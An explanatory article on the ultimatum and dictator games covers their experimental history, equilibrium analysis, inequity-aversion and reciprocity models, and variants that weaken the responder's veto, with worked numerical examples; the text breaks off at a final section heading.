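# The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the limits of reputation

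## The two games and the two kinds of reputation

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists and psychologists use them to study bargaining, fairness and generosity. The only difference in their rules is that the second person can refuse the division in the ultimatum game, leaving both with nothing, but must accept it in the dictator game.

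Suppose an experimenter puts up $10, and the first player decides to keep $8 and pass on $2. Under ultimatum rules, this is only a proposal. If the second player accepts, the players go home with $8 and $2. If the second player refuses, the experimenter keeps the $10, so refusing costs the second player $2 and the first player $8. Under dictator rules, the first player's decision is final. The players are called the proposer and the responder in the ultimatum game, and the dictator and the recipient in the dictator game.

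### The rules in notation

The proposer offers the responder *y* out of a fixed sum *p*, called the pie, where *y* can be anything from 0 to *p*. The variable *a* equals 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if the responder refuses, so the proposer earns *a*(*p* − *y*) and the responder earns *ay*. Güth and Kocher (2013) set out the game this way in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, but with different letters. The responder sees *y* before choosing *a*, so the answer can depend on the offer. For example, a responder who would accept $4 but refuse $2 has *a* = 1 when *y* is $4 and *a* = 0 when *y* is $2.

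The dictator game is the ultimatum game with *a* fixed at 1 for every offer. The payoffs become *p* − *y* and *y*, and only the first player makes a choice. How the first player divides the money doesn't change the total, so only a refusal can waste money in either game, and the dictator game doesn't allow refusals.

Game theorists usually begin with players who care only about their own money. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation that could arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could earn more by changing only their own. For example, if a proposer offers $5 and a responder plans to refuse anything less, they are in a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing alone. But the responder's threat is doubtful, because a responder who cared only about money would accept $1 rather than get nothing. A subgame perfect equilibrium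 rules out such plans by requiring that every threat be worth carrying out if the moment came. In a single ultimatum game, this requirement leaves the responder with next to nothing.

All of this concerns one-shot play, in which two people meet once and nothing they do affects what they earn later. In repeated play, the same people go through several rounds, with the same partner or with new ones, and have to weigh money now against money in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much a dollar in the next round is worth today. With δ = 0.9, $5 in the next round is worth $4.50 now. A low δ can stand for impatience, or for a good chance that there will be no next round. Whether a reputation is worth building depends on δ, because reputations tend to cost money at first and bring it in later. Suppose a responder refuses $2 today so as to get $5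 instead of $2 tomorrow. If the refusal is sure to work and only one more round counts, the responder gives up $2 for a gain worth 3δ dollars today, which is worthwhile only if δ is above two thirds.

### Where the games came from

The game theorist John Harsanyi was writing about ultimatum games in 1961, before there were any experiments on them. The first experiment goes back to September 1977, when Werner Güth was in his first month as a professor at the University of Cologne. Wulf Albers and Günther Bamberg had organised a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists. They were offering money to people who would run experiments, and Güth got 1,000 German marks.

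In his survey with Kocher, Güth recalls the reasons for the ultimatum experiment's design. Bargaining experiments at the time were usually run face to face, and participants could talk freely, so physical attraction or an old acquaintance might sway the result. Güth wanted to exclude such influences and use the simplest strategic model of bargaining he could find. He also knew of experiments in which people allocated rewards to others who had no say, and often did so fairly. This raised the question of whether they would still be fair if the recipients could respond. Something close to the dictator game therefore helped inspire the ultimatum experiment, although textbooks tend to present the dictator game as an ultimatum game without the option to refuse.

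Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the results five years later in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the main figures. In 21 games with 4 or 10 marks to divide, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer was 32% and responders refused five of the 21 offers. These refusals were harder for the theory to explain than the generous offers, because a proposer who offers half may only be guarding against a refusal, whereas a responder who refuses a positive sum clearly gives up money.

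Proposers in the ultimatum game might make fair offers only because they fear refusal, so the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler removed the option to refuse. In one experiment from their 1986 paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, 161 psychology students at Cornell University each divided $20 with an anonymous classmate. They could either keep $18 and give the other student $2, or split the money evenly. Of the 161, 122 (76%) chose the even split. Kahneman and colleagues considered this stronger evidence of fairness to strangers than any ultimatum offer, because these students had no refusal to fear.

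The figure is impressive, but students could give only $2 or $10, so one who would have liked to give $5 had to pick between them. The stakes were also low, since the experimenters drew only eight pairs for payment, which gave each decision about a one in twenty chance of counting. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) credits this study with the first dictator experiment in economics. He also calls the choice hypothetical, which goes slightly too far because the eight pairs were to receive real money.

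The two-person form of the dictator game that later researchers took as standard comes from Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*. They ran both games, with and without real payment, to test whether a taste for fairness alone could explain ultimatum offers. If it could, offers should have been the same whether or not the recipient could refuse them, but they differed significantly between the two games when the money was real.

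Their dictators sat in one room and the recipients in another. Each pair had $5 or $10 to share, and the dictator was no longer limited to two options. The instructions kept some of the language of bargaining, saying that the money had been "provisionally allocated to each pair" and that the person in room A could "propose" how much each would receive (quoted in Bolton, Katok and Zwick 1998, *Dictator game giving*). A dictator might well have read that as a hint that the money belonged partly to the other person. Lehtinen (2024), in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, a master's thesis on the game's history and methods, points out that the dictators could also notice one another because they shared a room, which later experimenters have generally avoided.

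### Why "dictator", and why "game" is a loose word for it

Kahneman and colleagues called the player who divides the money the "allocator". The name that stuck was "dictator", because that player alone decides the final division, according to EconPort (2006), an online library for experimental economics. The term implies nothing about character, and it applies even to a player who gives away the whole $10.

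The word "game" fits less well. Bolton and colleagues call the full name "a bit of a misnomer" because only one person makes a decision, and MathWorld's *Dictator Game* defines it as a decision experiment. Lehtinen objects that the other party does not play. In game theory, a game has at least two players whose choices affect one another, so each has to think about what the other will do. A proposer dividing $10 in the ultimatum game, for example, has to guess whether the responder will accept $3. Because the recipient cannot reject a dictator's split, finding the equilibrium only requires finding the split the dictator likes best, which for somebody who cares only about money is keeping the $10.

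### Whose reputation, and what it can do

Play either game more than once, or let word get around, and the players acquire records. Two of these records are easy to confuse.

The responder's reputation is what proposers know or believe about the offers he has accepted or refused before. It matters because it is evidence of his acceptance threshold, the smallest offer he will take, which proposers normally cannot see. Thresholds differ from person to person and are often well above zero. In another of their experiments, Kahneman and colleagues had students at the University of British Columbia mark each possible offer from a $10 pie, between $0.50 and $5, as acceptable or unacceptable. The average minimum was between $2.00 and $2.59, depending on the group. If a proposer hears that her responder turned down $3 last week and concludes that his threshold is $4, her best offer is $4. She would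 keep $6, whereas an offer of $3 would leave her with nothing.

The dictator's reputation is what others know or believe about how much he has given before. Suppose a dictator gave nothing to his last three recipients, and the fourth has heard about it. She may think badly of him, but she can't reject his decision, so his record doesn't stop him from keeping the $10 again.

Here, to discipline players means to make it pay for them to give more rather than less, even if they care only about money. A player's record can do this only if another player knows it and has a move that changes the first player's payoff. Whether a record of refusals is worth having depends on the same two conditions.

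A responder's reputation can affect what he earns, because later proposers may know about his refusals when they decide what to offer him. This can give him a reason to refuse a low offer today. His reputation therefore constrains the current proposer indirectly, by making him more willing to refuse an offer and leave her without the money.

In the dictator game the second condition fails, because under the basic rules recipients have no move, even if they know everything the dictator has ever done. According to UBC Sauder's *Dictator Game*, a reference page for researchers, experimenters can run the game over successive rounds, keep the pairs together or reshuffle them, and reveal or hide who is playing with whom. These choices change what players know about each other, but none of them gives the recipient any power over the dictator. Even a right to refuse would not help the recipient if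 refusing cost the dictator nothing.

The 1986 study includes a case in which both conditions held in effect. After dividing the $20, the students went on to a second stage, in which only those not drawn for payment in the first could be paid. The experimenters would match each student with two classmates, and the student had to decide what to do if one had split the money evenly and the other had taken $18. The student could share $10 equally with the even splitter or $12 equally with the uneven one, and the classmate left out would get nothing. Seventy-four percent of the students gave up a dollar to favour the even splitter, as did 26 of 32 students in a class that had not taken part in the first stage. The students did not know what their own two classmates had done, but their instructions made the payments depend on it, so how a dictator had divided the money could still change what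 he earned.

The second stage could not have influenced the original divisions, because the experimenters announced it only after the first was over. Even if the students had known about it, somebody who cared only about money would still have taken the $18, leaving aside the lotteries that decided which students received money. An even split meant giving up $8. In the second stage, at the rates observed, an even splitter matched against an uneven one could expect about $3.70 (a 74% chance of $5) and the uneven one about $1.56 (a 26% chance of $6), so a good record was worth only $2.14 more. The two conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. The dictator also has to expect the move, and it has to cost him more than he saves by giving less.

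Sometimes the person who can reward or punish a dictator is not a player in the game. Bolton and colleagues consider a dictator who suspects that the experimenter will see him make a greedy choice and leave him out of future paid sessions. The experimenter would then know what he had done and control some of his later income, so even a purely selfish dictator would have a reason to leave something for the recipient. A dictator who expects no such penalty may still give because he dislikes looking greedy. This motive is image concern, which means caring about how one is seen even when nobody can reward or punish. Image concern is a preference that a dictator who cares only about money does not have.

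## What the power to refuse changes in theory

### Players who want only money

Suppose first that both players care only about their own money and meet once. Every division of the $10 in the ultimatum game is then a Nash equilibrium outcome, as Güth and Kocher point out. For any amount *y* from $0 to $10, suppose the responder plans to accept *y* or more and refuse anything less, and the proposer offers exactly *y*. She can't gain by offering more, because he would have accepted *y*, and if she offers less she gets nothing. He can't gain by refusing *y*, and his plan to refuse smaller offers costs him nothing because she doesn't make one. Both players can also end up with nothing in equilibrium. If the responder plans to refuse everything and the proposer offers nothing, neither can do better by changing only their own plan.

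Subgame perfection removes nearly all of these equilibria, because a responder who wants only money would not carry out a threat to refuse a positive offer. He is indifferent only when offered $0.

If the proposer can offer any fraction of a cent, only one equilibrium survives: she offers nothing and he accepts. She wouldn't offer a positive sum, because he would also accept half of it. He can't refuse $0, even some of the time, because she would then want to offer slightly more, and whatever amount she chose, a smaller one would be better for her. Real money comes in cents, which allows a second equilibrium in which she offers one cent and he accepts it but would refuse $0.

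Game theorists can reach the same answer by deleting weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never earns less and sometimes earns more. A plan to refuse $2 is weakly dominated by an otherwise identical plan to accept it. The dominance is only weak because the plan to refuse loses money only when somebody offers $2, so a responder who never gets that offer has no chance to learn that accepting it is better.

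Gale, Binmore and Samuelson simulated this kind of learning in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995). Their players divided a pie of 40 units, and the smallest possible offer was one unit. The game has forty equilibria in which the offer equals the responder's acceptance threshold, and only the one with an offer of one unit is subgame perfect. In the simulation, strategies that earned more than average became more common. When all strategies started out equally common, proposers ended up offering 9 units, a little over 20% of the pie.

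The result also held when players made some random errors. When proposers and responders made mistakes at the same rate, the offer settled at 7 units. It fell to one unit only when responders erred about a hundred times less often than proposers. Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to be more careless than proposers, since a mistake matters less when little money depends on it. So people who learn by trial and error and care only about money, not fairness, might keep offering a fifth of the pie.

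### Why a dictator has nothing to predict

The dictator's problem is much easier. If he wants only money, keeping everything is strictly better than any gift, whatever the recipient is like and whatever either of them believes. Keeping everything is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and since it involves no threats, subgame perfection rules nothing out. Generosity can't survive trial and error either, because a dictator who gives $2 loses $2 every time, whereas a responder's plan to refuse $2 may cost him nothing for years.

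If both players want only money, and each knows this about the other, the two games have almost the same outcome. In subgame perfect equilibrium, the proposer keeps at least $9.99, while the dictator keeps $10, so the power to refuse is worth at most a cent. It becomes valuable when the proposer thinks the responder might use it. In the table below, the proposer believes that responders accept $1 with probability 0.2, $3 with probability 0.6 and $5 for certain. These probabilities are invented.

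| Amount offered or given | Assumed chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings | Dictator's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × $9 = $1.80 | $9 |
| $3 | 0.6 | 0.6 × $7 = $4.20 | $7 |
| $5 | 1 | 1 × $5 = $5.00 | $5 |

The proposer does best with the largest of these offers and the dictator with the smallest gift, although both want only money. Suppose the proposer raises her offer from $3 to $5. In six cases out of ten, the responder would have accepted $3, so she gives up $2 unnecessarily, which costs her $1.20 on average across all ten cases. In the other four, she earns $5 instead of nothing, which adds $2.00 to the same average, so she comes out 80 cents ahead. A dictator who makes the same change loses the full $2 and gains nothing.

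The proposer's best offer depends on how likely she thinks responders are to accept. If she thinks they accept $3 with probability 0.8, that offer earns her $5.60 on average, and she should make it instead of offering $5. The two offers are equally good when the probability is 5/7, or about 71%. Anything she learns about the responder, including a reputation for refusing, affects her best offer by changing these probabilities. It can't affect a dictator's best offer in this way, because the recipient can't refuse.

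The proposer therefore faces a strategic choice, since the outcome depends on the responder, while the dictator makes a single-person decision. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, extend the contrast to motives. In games like the ultimatum game, people may act on beliefs about what others will do next and about the intentions behind what others have already done. Neither kind of belief is relevant in the dictator game, at least within the experiment.

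### Adding a dislike of inequality

So far the chances of acceptance have come from nowhere. To explain them, a theory has to give people a reason to turn down money. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to pay to avoid them. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *z*, the first player's utility, meaning how good the outcome is by his or her own lights, is

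*U* = *x* − α · max(*z* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *z*, 0).

The number α measures how much the player dislikes getting less than the other player, and β measures how much the player dislikes getting more. At most one penalty applies at a time. With α = β = 0, the formula describes a player who wants only money.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so being ahead never bothers a person more than being behind. They assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. Somebody with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce his lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. A negative β would describe somebody who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because including them would hardly affect the results. They put no upper limit on α.

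Now consider a responder who faces an offer *y* of less than half the pie. If he accepts, he is behind by *p* − 2*y*, so his utility is *y* − α(*p* − 2*y*). If he refuses, both players get nothing and his utility is zero. He accepts if

*y* − α(*p* − 2*y*) ≥ 0, which is the same as *y* ≥ α*p* / (1 + 2α).

His acceptance threshold is therefore α/(1 + 2α) of the pie. With $10 to divide, the threshold is $2 if α is 1/3, $3 if α is 0.75 and about $4.44 if α is 4. It never reaches $5, however large α is. He also accepts any offer above $5, because with β below 1 he values his share more than he dislikes the inequality in his favour.

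A responder who refuses an offer gives up his own share and removes the proposer's. Refusing $2 out of $10 takes $4 from the proposer for each dollar the responder gives up, while refusing $4 takes only $1.50. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player who has less than the other will give up a dollar if this takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the other player. That threshold is $2 for α = 1 and $1.25 for α = 4, so a responder with α = 1 accepts $4 and one with α = 4 refuses it.

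A proposer who knows the responder's α offers exactly his threshold if her own β is below 1/2. If her β is above 1/2, she prefers an even split and offers half.

The dictator faces no threshold. If he gives *y*, up to half of the pie, he is ahead by *p* − 2*y* and his utility is

*p* − *y* − β(*p* − 2*y*).

Each further dollar the dictator gives costs him a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it changes his utility by 2β − 1. If β is greater than 1/2, this change is positive, and he gives until the split is even. If β is less than 1/2, he gives nothing. If β is exactly 1/2, he is indifferent between all amounts up to half. He never gives more than half, because he would lose money and end up with less than the other player.

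The dictator's rule doesn't contain α. His own α doesn't affect his choice because he is never behind when he gives half or less. The recipient's α may be large, but she can't act on it. If she has α = 1 and the dictator keeps the whole $10, her utility is −10. As a responder, she could have raised it to zero by refusing.

A proposer's offer thus depends on her own β and on what she believes about the responder's α, whereas a dictator's gift depends on β alone. *Other-Regarding Preferences* (Cooper and Kagel, 2013), a survey of the experiments, likewise attributes refusals to a dislike of having less than others and dictators' gifts to a dislike of having more. Simple altruism, meaning a desire for other people to have more money, could explain the gifts but not the refusals, which leave both players poorer.

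Because the model assumes that β is no larger than α, it predicts that anyone who gives half as a dictator will refuse any offer below $2.50 as a responder. Giving half requires a β of at least 1/2, so α must be at least 1/2 too. But refusing low offers doesn't imply giving half. Someone with α = 4 and β = 0 would turn down $4 as a responder and keep everything as a dictator.

### The same people in both games

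Fehr and Schmidt also worked out what happens when the proposer doesn't know the responder's α. They chose a distribution of preferences that roughly matched the offers and refusals in ultimatum experiments. In this population, 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have α = 0.5, 30% have α = 1, and 10% have α = 4. On a $10 pie, their thresholds are $0, $2.50, $3.33 and $4.44.

A proposer who wants only money should offer one of these thresholds, since anything in between costs more without persuading anyone else to accept. Offering $2.50 satisfies 60% of responders and earns her $4.50 on average. Offering $3.33 satisfies 90% and earns her $6.00. Offering $4.44 satisfies everyone but earns her only $5.56. She should therefore offer $3.33, a third of the pie, even though she doesn't care about fairness and would give nothing as a dictator.

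In the same distribution, 30% of people have β = 0, 30% have β = 0.25 and 40% have β = 0.6. As proposers, these groups offer $3.33, $4.44 and $5, which averages $4.33. As dictators, the first two groups give nothing and the third gives $5, for an average of $2.00. Removing the power to refuse therefore cuts the average by $2.33, although nobody's preferences have changed. The people with β = 0.25 reduce their offers the most. Their dislike of being ahead is strong enough to make them offer $1.11 more than the first group when this also makes acceptance certain, but too weak to make them give money away for equality alone.

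These figures illustrate the model. Fehr and Schmidt chose the preferences to fit the ultimatum results, so the match with those results does not test it. They also acknowledge that the model is too extreme in predicting that dictators give either nothing or half, since many real dictators give an amount in between.

This happens because the formula is linear, so every dollar of advantage bothers the dictator equally. They suggest letting large advantages bother him more per dollar than small ones. For example, if his penalty for being ahead were one sixteenth of the square of the gap, he would give $3. By then the gap is down to $4, and each further dollar he gave would reduce the penalty by less than a dollar. With this change, the simple rule about β = 1/2 no longer holds, but α still doesn't affect the gift.

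A right to refuse has these effects only if a refusal can cancel the division. In another of Fehr and Schmidt's examples, several responders face the same offer, and a random draw picks one of those who accept to receive it. A responder who refuses cannot prevent the inequality if somebody else accepts. If even one responder has α = 0 and the proposer's β is not very high, the only subgame perfect outcome is an offer of nothing, however much the other responders dislike inequality. Fehr and Schmidt compare this with a small experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere, with five responders to each proposer. By the fifth and last round, the average offer had fallen to 15% of the pie, and 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing.

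### Intentions, and a recipient without a move

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, only the final amounts matter. Real responders also seem to care about what the proposer could have done instead. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) reports an experiment in which proposers chose between two divisions, one of which was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the alternative was an even split, 44% of responders refused the 8–2 division. When the alternative was 2 for the proposer and 8 for the responder, only 27% did. With a fixed α, the refusal rates should have been the same, because anybody with α above 1/3 refuses 2 out of 10 in either case. Fehr and Schmidt allow that α may partly stand for a reaction to bad intentions, but then α has to change with the situation.

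Reciprocity models deal with intentions directly. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, assumes that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. When the total is fixed, as it is here, he measures a player's kindness as the amount given minus the midpoint of the possible amounts, divided by their range. For a dictator who has $10 and gives *y*, this is (*y* − 5)/10. Keeping everything scores −0.5, an even split 0, and giving everything away 0.5.

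The recipient can't be kind or unkind in return. Nothing she does changes the dictator's earnings, so the range is zero, and in that case Rabin sets kindness to zero. This has a surprising consequence for the dictator. In Rabin's model, a player's utility is

own money + (kindness received) × (1 + kindness shown).

The dictator receives no kindness, so the second term disappears and only the money is left. He keeps the $10, just as somebody with no sense of fairness would. The recipient minds this, so her utility is half a unit lower than her money alone would make it.

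Rabin applies this to a case similar to the dictator game, though not to the dictator game itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Rabin changes the game so that one player has to cooperate. The other then always defects, because "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must." He adds that the second player's indifference is complete only because he left pure altruism out of the model.

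Rabin's model also ignores the order of moves, so it fits the ultimatum game poorly. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the approach to games in which people take turns and revise their beliefs about one another's kindness as they play. They too hold that an action is neither kind nor unkind if it is the only one available, so a dictator in their model again has nothing to repay. They also deliberately leave out any concern for the distribution itself.

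Pure reciprocity can explain why a responder punishes a stingy proposer and why a recipient might resent a stingy dictator, but not why a dictator gives anything. A model that explains dictator giving must include some concern for the outcome itself.

Falk and Fischbacher include both. In their model, the kindness a player perceives is the gap between the two players' payoffs, multiplied by a factor for intentions. The factor is 1 if the other player had a real alternative. If not, it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Another number, ρ, measures how strongly a person responds to kindness. A dictator then gives the fraction

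½ × (1 − 1/(ερ))

of the pie if ερ is greater than 1, and nothing otherwise. In effect, he treats his own advantage as a favour from the recipient, but discounts it by ε because she had no say. With ρ = 5, he gives $4 if ε is 1, $3 if ε is 0.5 and nothing if ε is 0.2. If ε is 0, he gives nothing however large ρ is.

To see whether people make such a discount, Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that another person had divided 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate the kindness of different divisions from −100 to +100. The students rated receiving 8 francs at +62.0 on average when the other person could have chosen any whole-franc split, and at +41.1 when that split was the only one possible. They still saw some kindness in an advantage the other person had not chosen, which suggests an ε between 0 and 1. Applying this result to a dictator takes a further step, because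 the person in the questionnaire at least divided the money, whereas a recipient does nothing.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person who gives less as a dictator than she offers in the ultimatum game does so only because she no longer has to worry about refusal. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, part of the difference can come from having no voluntary acceptance to reward. A responder who accepts could have refused, so his acceptance counts as a deliberate kindness. A proposer with ρ = 5 therefore offers at least $4 whatever her ε is, though she might give nothing as a dictator. Even a proposer who was certain that the responder would accept might offer more than she would give as a dictator.

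## What happens to offers when refusal is weakened or removed

### The direct comparison

Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games to test the fairness hypothesis, the idea that fairness alone explains ultimatum offers. The hypothesis requires the whole distribution of offers to be the same in both games, not just the average, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. For example, the average is $2.50 if everyone gives $2.50, and also if half the players give $5 and the rest give nothing.

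Each dictator played once, with an anonymous partner. Forsythe and colleagues ran the $5 dictator game, paid and unpaid, in April and again in September to check that the results repeated. They ran a $10 version once, for real money only. According to Bolton and colleagues, everyone also received a fee for turning up.

Forsythe and colleagues rejected the hypothesis because the two paid games differed significantly. Doubling the pie from $5 to $10 didn't change this, and dictators gave similar proportions of both amounts. But paid dictators behaved differently from unpaid ones, and the results of the unpaid ultimatum game did not replicate. Hypothetical choices are therefore a poor guide to what people do when they play these games for real money.

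The $10 dictator game is also evidence against the opposite view, that people share only because they fear refusal. No recipient could refuse, yet 79% of the dictators gave something. The most common gift was $3, and 20% gave half.

In the dictator game, the responder loses the power he has in the ultimatum game over the proposer's money and his own, as well as the chance to react to the offer. Other experimenters have designed games that change these things separately. The table shows what each player receives if the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder refuses.

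| Game | Does the responder see the offer first? | Proposer receives | Responder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | Yes | $0 | $0 |
| Suleiman's game, if 80% of the pie survives | Yes | $6.40 | $1.60 |
| Impunity game | Yes | $8 | $0 |
| No-veto-cost game | Yes | $0 | $2 |
| Yes-no game | No | $0 | $0 |
| Dictator game | No refusal possible | $8 | $2 |

### Refusals that destroy part of the pie

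In Suleiman's 1996 game, a refusal shrinks both players' shares by the same factor. Güth and Kovács (2000), in *Why do people veto?*, use λ for the fraction that survives. If the responder refuses an offer of *y* from a pie of *p*, the proposer receives λ(*p* − *y*) and the responder receives λ*y*. This is the ultimatum game when λ = 0. When λ = 1, a refusal has no effect, so the proposer is effectively a dictator. The responder's veto power is 1 − λ, the fraction of the pie that a refusal destroys.

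Weakening the veto reduces what a refusal costs both the proposer and the responder. If 80% of the pie survives, refusing $2 out of $10 costs the responder 40 cents and the proposer $1.60, instead of $2 and $8. The proposer still loses four times as much as the responder. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a refusal multiplies the responder's utility by λ, the fraction of the pie that survives, so refusing leaves him better off only if his utility from the offer was negative. His acceptance threshold is therefore the same for every λ below 1.

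The proposer's calculation does change, because she loses less if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts with probability *q*, the proposer earns (*p* − *y*)(*q* + (1 − *q*)λ) on average. The next table uses the invented acceptance probabilities from the earlier example, which are 0.2 for $1, 0.6 for $3 and 1 for $5.

| Offer | λ = 0 | λ = 1/3 | λ = 2/3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.80 | $4.20 | $6.60 | $9.00 |
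| $3 | $4.20 | $5.13 | $6.07 | $7.00 |
| $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The proposer's best offer falls from $5 to $3 and then to $1 as the veto weakens, even though the responder is just as willing to refuse as before.

Güth and Kovács found much the same pattern among 80 students at the University of Debrecen in Hungary. The pie was 3,000 forints, then worth about $12, and each proposer made four offers, one for each value of λ. In the first round, proposers offered 36% of the pie when a refusal would destroy everything, 28% when it would destroy two thirds, 25% when it would destroy one third and 12% when the responder had no veto. Acceptance thresholds barely moved, averaging about 42% of the pie with the full veto and 44% with each of the weaker ones. The most common threshold was always half.

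The responders in this experiment had to buy their veto. Each received 1,500 forints and stated the most he would pay for each strength of veto. The experimenters then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than his limit, he bought the veto at that price. Otherwise, the pair played the dictator game. His limit affected only whether he bought the veto, not what he paid, so he had no reason to misstate it.

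On average, responders were willing to pay 381 forints for the full veto, 513 for the one that destroyed two thirds of the pie and 613 for the one that destroyed a third, even though the stronger vetoes were worth more. Over both rounds, the average offer was 1,078 forints under the full veto and 353 with no veto. A responder who planned to accept every offer would therefore have gained 725 forints from the full veto, 489 from the two-thirds veto and 417 from the one-third veto.

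Responders didn't know these averages. In the first round they expected a dictator to give them 1,030 forints, almost three times the actual average of 363. This optimism could explain why they would pay so little for the full veto, but not why they would pay more for a weaker one. Güth and Kovács suggest that responders expected to turn down low offers and preferred a veto that would waste less money when they did.

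According to Güth and Kovács's summary, Suleiman also found that offers were higher when the veto was strong. They were about 50% higher when a refusal destroyed at least 80% of the pie than when it destroyed 20% or nothing. But proposers gave more when the responder had no veto than when he could destroy 20%. A weak threat may have made the division seem like bargaining and so made proposers less generous. Güth and Kovács found no such reversal, though the weakest veto they tried was stronger, at one third. Their proposers also knew that responders already had up to 1,500 forints, which may be why they gave only 12% as dictators, compared with 28% in Suleiman's experiment.

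### When only one player loses

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gives up his own share, but the proposer keeps hers. Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used the game in 1995 to compare two explanations of generous offers in the ultimatum game. Proposers might fear that responders would punish a low offer, or they might not want the experimenter to see them being greedy.

Proposers chose between splitting $4 evenly and taking the larger part of an uneven split, which ranged from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and $0.20. Three groups, each with ten proposers and ten responders, played ten rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. One group played an ultimatum game in which the experimenter could observe their choices. Another played the same game, but the experimenter could not tell who had chosen what. The third played the impunity game, and the experimenter could observe their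 choices.

If both players want only money, the proposer takes the larger share and the responder accepts. Over the last five rounds, this happened in 30% of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46% of those hidden from the experimenter and 100% of the impunity games. Removing the threat of punishment had a much larger effect than removing the observer. Each percentage comes from 50 games but only ten proposers, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall size of the difference.

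The result is hard to reconcile with behaviour in the dictator game. Like a dictator, a proposer in the impunity game can't lose money through a refusal, yet in those rounds none chose the equal split, even when the alternative left the other player with 20 cents. Bolton and colleagues looked for the reason in a later experiment. One possibility was that proposers had too few offers to choose from. Someone who wants to give $1 out of $4, but can give only $2 or 20 cents, may choose 20 cents.

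Bolton and colleagues settled on a different explanation for the gap between the two sets of results. They found that dictators decide how much to give from the money available in the whole session, not in each game. In the impunity experiment, a proposer who took the larger share in all ten rounds still left the other players $10 out of $40, or 25%, which is close to what many dictators give in a single game.

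Later impunity experiments have produced more even splits. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) compared the two games online. Proposers never learned of refusals, so a refusal couldn't embarrass them, and the impunity proposer was in the same strategic position as a dictator. In the first experiment, with 1,542 people, the average offer out of 10 cents was 4.82 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.81 in the impunity game. In the second, the averages were 4.79 and 4.32 pence out of 10. The gap is clear in both experiments but small compared with Bolton and Zwick's, and the stakes were tiny.

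Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara also asked some participants in the second experiment to do what they thought was morally right. The average offer in the impunity game then rose to 4.92, almost the same as the 4.95 in the ultimatum game. The request had little effect on ultimatum proposers, most of whom already offered half.

Refusals in the impunity game are harder to explain. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, no responder should refuse, because one who turns down $2 out of $10 loses $2 and falls from $6 to $8 behind the proposer. Yet the average acceptance threshold in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's first experiment was 3.08 cents out of 10. *Gender Identification and Stake Size Effects in the Impunity Game* (Doñate-Buendía, Bejarano and García-Gallego, 2023) cites earlier research in which responders refused unfair offers 30–40% of the time. Anger, pride or a moral rule might make someone refuse,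 but the refusal can't be a message to the proposer if she never learns of it.

Doñate-Buendía and colleagues found few refusals among their 1,210 online participants, and proposers offered about 35%. But they asked people to imagine a partner and paid them through a prize draw in which everyone had the same chance, so the choices were hypothetical.

The reverse arrangement lets the responder cancel the proposer's share and keep his own. Rodriguez-Lara (2016) calls this the no-veto-cost game in *Equity and bargaining power in ultimatum games*. Refusing costs the responder nothing, so one who cares only about money is indifferent between accepting and refusing. He can therefore carry out any threat to refuse without losing money, and subgame perfection no longer singles out a low offer.

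A dislike of inequality gives a definite prediction. Suppose the responder refuses an offer *y* of less than half. He keeps *y* and the proposer gets nothing, so he is ahead by *y* and his utility is *y* − β*y*. If he accepts, his utility is *y* − α(*p* − 2*y*). He therefore accepts only if

*y* ≥ α*p* / (2α + β).

In the ultimatum game the denominator was 2α + 1. Because β is less than 1, a responder with a positive α has a higher threshold in this game. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a $10 pie, the threshold rises from $2.50 to $4.

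Güth and Huck (1997), in *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship*, had participants play four of these games: the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the two games in which a refusal costs only one player money. Proposers offered the most when the responder could cancel only the proposer's share. Offers were lower in the ultimatum game, lower again in the dictator game, and lowest in the impunity game, where a refusal cancels only the responder's share.

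Most of this ranking fits the model, but the last step doesn't, because an impunity proposer should act exactly like a dictator. Bolton and colleagues also could think of no reason why a right to refuse that can't hurt the proposer should change what the proposer gives. In Güth and Huck's experiment, only the proposers knew whether the pie was large or small, so responders couldn't always tell a fair offer from a mean one. That may have affected how much offers differed between the games.

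### Refusing without seeing the offer

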